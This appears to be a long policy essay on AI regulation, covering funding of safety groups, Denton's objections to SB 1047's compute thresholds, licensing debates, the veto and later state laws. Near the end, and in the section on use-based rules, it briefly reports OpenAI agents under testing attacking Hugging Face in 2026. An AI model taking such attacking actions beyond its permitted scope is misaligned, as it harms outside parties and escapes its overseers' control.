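- **SB 1047, 2024.** The Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill, as Pirate Wires noted with disapproval, while OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it.
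- **Chip exports, 2025.** Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a Horizon fellow, introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. His office had also joined Senator Elizabeth Warren's in questioning Nvidia's dealings with China. His office did not say whether the fellow had worked on the bill.
- **Subpoenas, 2025.** OpenAI sent legal demands to several AI safety nonprofits, including Encode, according to *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*. Companies do not usually subpoena their own proxies.

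These cases are strong evidence against the idea of a single front for the whole industry, but they help less in judging whether some groups favor Anthropic in particular. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy". *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* answers that a sophisticated strategist would not make an enemy of the federal government. That is a fair point about tactics, but a company that wants favorable rules can still misjudge how to get them.

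The conflict of interest at Anthropic is also growing. Its founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their wealth, and Thibeau expects the company's stock offering to send billions of dollars through EA institutions. Groups that hope for those donations will have a reason to criticize Anthropic less, even if no one asks them to. In 2023 a defender could say that Moskovitz's stake was small compared with his fortune, but that defense does not work for donors whose wealth comes from Anthropic.

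A policy can harm competition even if its supporters are sincere. The economist Robin Hanson, a former effective altruist, told Politico that many in the movement think "fewer players who are more carefully watched" would be safer. Someone who believes this may support rules that protect large companies without taking money from them. Open Philanthropy's spokesperson denied that frontier rules would have this effect, arguing that they would burden the richest developers and leave small ones alone. Even if Denton was wrong about proxies, he could still be right that the rules would entrench large companies, depending on how they work.

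### Industry's own money

Defenders of EA groups often answer that the AI industry spends far more, and the available figures for election campaigns support them. Leading the Future, a political committee whose donors include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, raised $125 million in 2025, according to Pixel Envy's *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*. Public First, a rival organization that wants more safeguards, was aiming to raise at least $50 million. Anthropic gave it $20 million, so AI companies and their leaders now fund both sides.

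The comparison is different for policy staff. Hanson called the money for AI fellows "overwhelmingly lopsided" in EA's favor in 2023, and people who disagreed had few organizations of their own. A campaign donation can help elect a friendly senator, but a fellow may help write the senator's bill. In a short forum post, Open Philanthropy staff member lukeprog credited most concrete progress on the worst AI risks to dozens of people working quietly for years. He meant this as praise, but it also explains why critics care more about the fellowships than the sums alone would suggest.

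The Bull Moose Project counted more than $611 million in donations from the EA network to candidates, political groups and safety organizations. This total can't be compared with Leading the Future's because it combines campaign money with grants to nonprofits. Pixel Envy pointed out that the New York Post had reported these figures and quoted the director of Build American AI without saying who paid for that group, which Leading the Future runs. Build American AI has a $10 million campaign for a uniform national AI policy, and a marketing agency working for it offered influencers $5,000 for a TikTok video about the Chinese threat. Build American AI fits Denton's description of a new and lavishly funded industry proxy better than most EA groups do, although he was warning about proxies that wanted more regulation.

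## His case against compute thresholds and licensing

Denton made his case against compute thresholds in "California's Gift to Big Tech", published on June 12, 2024. A compute threshold is the amount of computation used in training above which a rule applies to a model. At the time, SB 1047 was awaiting a vote in the State Assembly. State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, had introduced the bill in February, and the Senate had approved it 32 to 1 in May. Denton's only known comment on licensing is part of a sentence in a May 2024 article.

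### How the bill worked when he wrote

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) measured training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. Its June 5 text covered a model only if training took more than 10^26 operations and that much computing would cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. An earlier version also covered models trained with enough computing power to perform as well on common benchmarks as a 10^26-operation model could in 2024. Training methods keep getting more efficient, so within a few years a small company might have met this "similar-performance" test on a modest budget. The June text dropped that test, as Denton acknowledged.

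A common estimate of training compute is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens, the small pieces of text a model learns from. For a model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, that gives 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, about a sixteenth of the threshold. The same model would have needed about 238 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Denton wrote that only a handful of the most advanced systems, such as GPT-4, could reach it. But according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the most advanced models of the day had used only about a tenth of that amount, so the bill was aimed at models that did not exist yet.

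Denton also described the threshold as 10^26 operations "per second", but the bill set it as a total. This mistake is common and does not affect his argument. The bill did use a rate elsewhere, defining a computing cluster as machines capable of at least 10^20 operations per second.

Before training a covered model, developers had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down fully and write a safety protocol that set out the tests they would run. The protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" that the model would not have a hazardous capability, or that safeguards would keep the risk from being unreasonable. Hazardous capabilities included helping someone cause mass casualties with a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, or do $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Every year a senior officer had to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, and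 developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident.

A new Frontier Model Division in the state's Department of Technology would receive these documents, publish summaries, issue guidance and charge fees. The attorney general could sue violators. The fine for a first violation could reach 10 percent of the cost of the model's training compute, or about $10 million for the cheapest model covered.

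### What Denton objected to

Denton made four objections in the article, which the Heritage Foundation republished:

- The bill rested on a "faulty premise", that a model's size or power makes it inherently dangerous.
- Its reporting rules would put "an undue burden on developers with meager resources".
- The Frontier Model Division would be a "bureaucratic Leviathan" that could demand compliance from companies of any size.
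- Smaller companies would find it nearly impossible to compete, so a few giants would become more dominant.

He preferred use-based regulation, which would look at "how the model or tool is actually used" and reduce specific risks. His only example of such a risk was privacy violations.

### Small developers

A company that spends $100 million on computing for one model does not have meager resources. Denton thought the cost test was insufficient, but he did not explain how a firm below it would come under the reporting rules or name a small developer that would. He was also wrong to say that the Division could make demands of companies of any size. Developers of covered models had to follow its guidance, and companies that ran very large computing clusters had a few other duties.

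The developers most likely to be caught by accident were those who fine-tune other people's models, which means training a finished model further on new data. The June text treated a fine-tuned model as a new one only if the extra training used more than a quarter of the original compute. For a covered model, that much training would cost at least $25 million. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less compute. The Assembly committee cited OpenAI's statement that a model's behavior starts to change after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens. By the same formula as before, that is about 8.4 × 10^16 FLOP for a 70-billion-parameter model.

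But these numbers also gave large developers reason to worry, because if a startup could change a model's behavior so cheaply without becoming responsible for it, much of the responsibility stayed with the original developer. According to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024), Meta argued that companies would stop releasing open models for fear of being held responsible for everything other people did with them. Startups build on those models, so a law that never applied to them could still hurt them. This is a better argument than Denton's claim about reporting rules, and it fits his wider defense of open source.

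Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, predicted that if SB 1047 passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year. The bill failed and Chinese models took the lead anyway, so something else must have caused it.

Some claims about the burden were wrong. More than 130 founders signed a letter from the startup incubator Y Combinator warning that developers could go to jail for failing to anticipate misuse. The Markup traced this claim to the perjury clause, which would have punished developers for lying to the state about a model's design or testing.

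### Was it a gift to Big Tech?

Large companies criticized the bill. Google said it would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI, and Meta and Microsoft also sent lawmakers long critical letters. OpenAI (2024) formally opposed the bill in August, arguing that the federal government should regulate frontier models and that companies might leave the state. Fortune (2024) also listed venture capitalists, startups and open-source groups among the critics.

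On July 23 Anthropic (2024) said it did not support the bill as written. It wanted the state to punish companies for actual catastrophes instead of enforcing safety standards in advance, and it wanted to abolish the Frontier Model Division. The company warned that an agency with broad, vague powers might harm "the startup ecosystem or independent developers", which partly supports Denton's third objection. After the bill was amended, Anthropic wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom on August 21 that the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs, though it was not certain. It said the bill would affect large labs like itself "while largely exempting smaller players".

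A company can oppose a law that costs it money and still benefit if the law hurts its rivals more. SB 1047 could have hurt challengers just above its threshold in this way. A startup planning its first $100 million training run would have had to write the same kind of protocol as Google, with fewer lawyers and no existing safety team. But this is a problem for a few well-funded companies, not for the small independent developers Denton described. Big Tech's trade associations also tried to defeat the bill, which suggests that Big Tech was not behind it. *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*, from the trade group Chamber of Progress, quotes an opponent who calls the bill "a play for regulatory capture".

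Denton's article also left out the parts of the bill meant to help smaller players. Developers of covered models had to publish uniform prices and could not discriminate unlawfully among customers. Anthropic asked lawmakers to remove the pricing rule. The state would also plan a public computing cluster, CalCompute, for researchers and startups. The bill also protected employees who reported violations, a useful check on the unaccountable companies he had attacked in March. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that year, told CalMatters, in the article The Markup carried, that such a law would have prevented or exposed a 2022 breach of safety rules, in which Microsoft gave a few thousand users in India an OpenAI model without approval.

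Much of this opposition became public only after Denton wrote, so he could not have cited it, but it still makes his title hard to defend.

### Is compute a good measure of danger?

Supporters can defend a threshold as a quick way to decide which models deserve a closer look, without believing that size itself is dangerous. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, when there is no model to test. The bill then required tests of what the model could do. The developer of a large model that proved harmless would have had to do some paperwork, but the state would not have banned the model for being large.

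There is also evidence that compute tracks ability. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #40* describes a study that scored dozens of language models on common tests of ability and found a 96.5 percent correlation between the scores and the logarithm of training compute. More capable models also tended to do worse on a safety benchmark for weaponization risk, so there was some evidence connecting size to danger. The center's researchers ran the study and its political arm co-sponsored SB 1047, so readers may want to treat the findings with some care. The correlation was also measured on past models and may not hold for new methods.

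The case for training-compute thresholds began to weaken almost at once. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that does better when it has more computing power to "think" with before it answers. A threshold based on training doesn't count that later computation. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, pointed out that the much smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold. They also asked what counts as training. A company might use one model to write practice data for another, or restart a failed run from an earlier checkpoint, and it is not obvious whether a regulator should count that computation. Companies would have a reason to choose whichever answer kept them under the limit.

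The threshold can also cover too many models. As computing gets cheaper, more models will pass 10^26 operations, including some far from the frontier. The $100 million test limits this problem, but it would also exempt a dangerous model that costs $60 million to train. The Assembly committee thought that models trained with 10^26 operations might turn out to be harmless, and that a model with a tenth of that compute might one day cause a catastrophe.

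Denton was therefore right that size is a poor final test of danger. But this objection is hard to reconcile with his concern for small developers. If small models can be as dangerous as large ones, a law based on danger would have to cover the people who make small models, and the threshold he attacked was the main provision exempting them.

### The alternative of regulating uses

Denton wanted rules on uses, and *Policymakers Should Let Open Source Play a Role in the AI Revolution*, from the free-market think tank R Street, also favored rules aimed at "problematic actors and applications". This approach works well for familiar harms. For example, a law against using software to reject job applicants because of their race does not need to depend on how many operations were used to train the software.

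Regulating how AI is used works less well when the harm is catastrophic or when nobody has chosen the harmful use. Someone planning a biological attack is already willing to break the law, and punishing that person later would not bring back the victims. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still inside the company's own testing program, so a rule triggered by a product's use might not have applied until it was too late.

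Use-based rules can also burden small companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan argued that such rules are often more onerous than rules on models, because they add costs for every business that uses AI and so discourage adoption. Their examples included the European Union's AI Act, which sorts many systems by how risky their use is. Denton had attacked that law in *The U.S. Shouldn’t Go the Way of Europe on AI* (2024), a month before he recommended use-based rules to California. He complained that its definition of "high-risk" was too broad. Wanting a narrower list of uses would be consistent with both positions, but he never said what would be on it.

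Ball and Ramakrishnan proposed regulating large developers as organizations. The rules might apply once a company's yearly spending on AI research passed a set amount, and they would cover its security and internal conduct as well as its models. This approach avoids two of Denton's objections because it doesn't require judging how dangerous any particular model is and it exempts small firms. The rules would not cover a small firm that found a cheap way to build something dangerous.

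### The amendments and the veto

Lawmakers changed the bill a good deal over the summer. *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, from a website supporting the bill, explains that the new standard of "reasonable care" was already the most common one in liability law. The version that the California Legislature passed at the end of August differed from the one Denton had read in several ways:

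| | June 5 text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model counts as new | above 25% of the original compute | at 3 × 10^25 operations or more, costing over $10 million |
| Safety standard | reasonable assurance | reasonable care |
| State body | Frontier Model Division | Board of Frontier Models, within the Government Operations Agency |
| Outside audits | "as appropriate" | every year from 2026 |

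The bill no longer included the Division that Denton had called a Leviathan, but it kept some of the Division's powers. Starting in 2027, the agency could revise the compute threshold but not the $100 million test. The audits brought the bill closer to Denton's 2023 proposal, though these auditors would check whether a company had complied with the law rather than how its model reached decisions.

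Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29. He wrote that a focus on the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might be equally or more dangerous (Newsom, 2024). He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting or handled sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even basic functions of a large model. These objections resemble Denton's first objection and his alternative. But Newsom did not claim the bill would entrench large companies, and he said California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

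### Licensing

Denton commented on licensing in the article on Europe. He wrote that AI lobbying rose by 185 percent in 2023, mostly because a few tech giants were promoting "anticompetitive, licensing-based approaches" for their own benefit. He did not name the companies, say which proposal he meant or explain how licensing would reduce competition.

Altman suggested a licensing agency to the Senate in May 2023. That September, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework for a licensing system run by an independent oversight body. The system would cover advanced general-purpose models and high-risk uses such as facial recognition.

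Others spelled out the objection that Denton only mentioned. Soon after Altman's testimony, the conservative advocacy group Americans for Prosperity published *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products*, which called his licensing plan a "regulatory moat" and argued that regulation would crowd out competition. A license has a fixed cost in lawyers, tests and delay, which a large company can spread over more customers. The regulator also needs expertise, much of which is inside the companies it regulates. R Street warned that licensing would "decimate" open-source development.

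Altman later changed course. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, he and other executives urged a hands-off approach (Lima-Strong 2025), and the discussion was mostly about staying ahead of other countries (Fortune 2025). If OpenAI had wanted licensing to keep out competitors, it gave up the idea just as cheaper ones were becoming a serious threat. The change is equally hard to reconcile with the view that Altman's 2023 warnings were a settled commitment.

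SB 1047 was not a licensing bill. In June 2024 it relied on companies to certify their own compliance, and the Assembly committee denied that it created "a state-sponsored licensing regime". But the committee proposed that from 2028 developers would need a certificate from an accredited auditor to release a covered model, which would have worked much like a license. The final bill required audits, but Anthropic read the August version as not requiring companies to follow the auditors' recommendations.

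### After the veto

Newsom set up a working group on frontier models, and Wiener later introduced SB 53. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) records a 37 to 0 vote in the Senate. Newsom signed the bill in September 2025. It keeps the 10^26 compute threshold but reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, who must publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed that December, also concentrates on large developers. Both states moved somewhat toward regulating companies instead of models. A revenue test protects small firms more directly than a compute threshold can.

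Conservatives disagreed about what should come next. Daniel Cochrane of Heritage's Tech Policy Center wanted states to keep their power to regulate AI until Congress passed a full federal framework. But he also wanted narrow federal limits on bills like California's and Colorado's, which he said would "foist doomer AI standards" on the whole country. In May 2026 a group of America First leaders wrote a letter calling for mandatory government vetting of AI, which went much further than SB 1047.

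Heritage's Bret Swanson took nearly the opposite view that July. In *Sam Altman & Jensen Huang Visit Washington, D.C. at Our AI Moment*, Swanson (2026) called a partnership between government and "Big AI", formed in the name of safety, "the ultimate threat". He thought Anthropic and its allies might be getting "regulatory capture that cements one or two current leaders". His main evidence was that the White House had imposed export controls on the country's leading model in June, after Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was a dangerous cyberweapon. He recommended competition among open and closed models, and noted that Hugging Face had used a Chinese open model to repel the attack by OpenAI's agents.

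Swanson's argument is very close to Denton's of 2024 and has a similar weakness. The government blocked Anthropic's own product and Anthropic protested, which is strange if the company had captured its regulator. But the episode gives Swanson a better reason for concern than Denton had. SB 1047 would have required companies to follow published rules, whereas the White House, by Swanson's account, bypassed its own executive order to stop a single model. Officials with that much discretion could favor one company over another even if no company had asked them to.

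The licensing dispute also resumed in August 2026, when David Sacks said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driver's licenses. Fortune's *Tech regulation* ran under a headline saying that plenty of industries thrive despite safety regulation.
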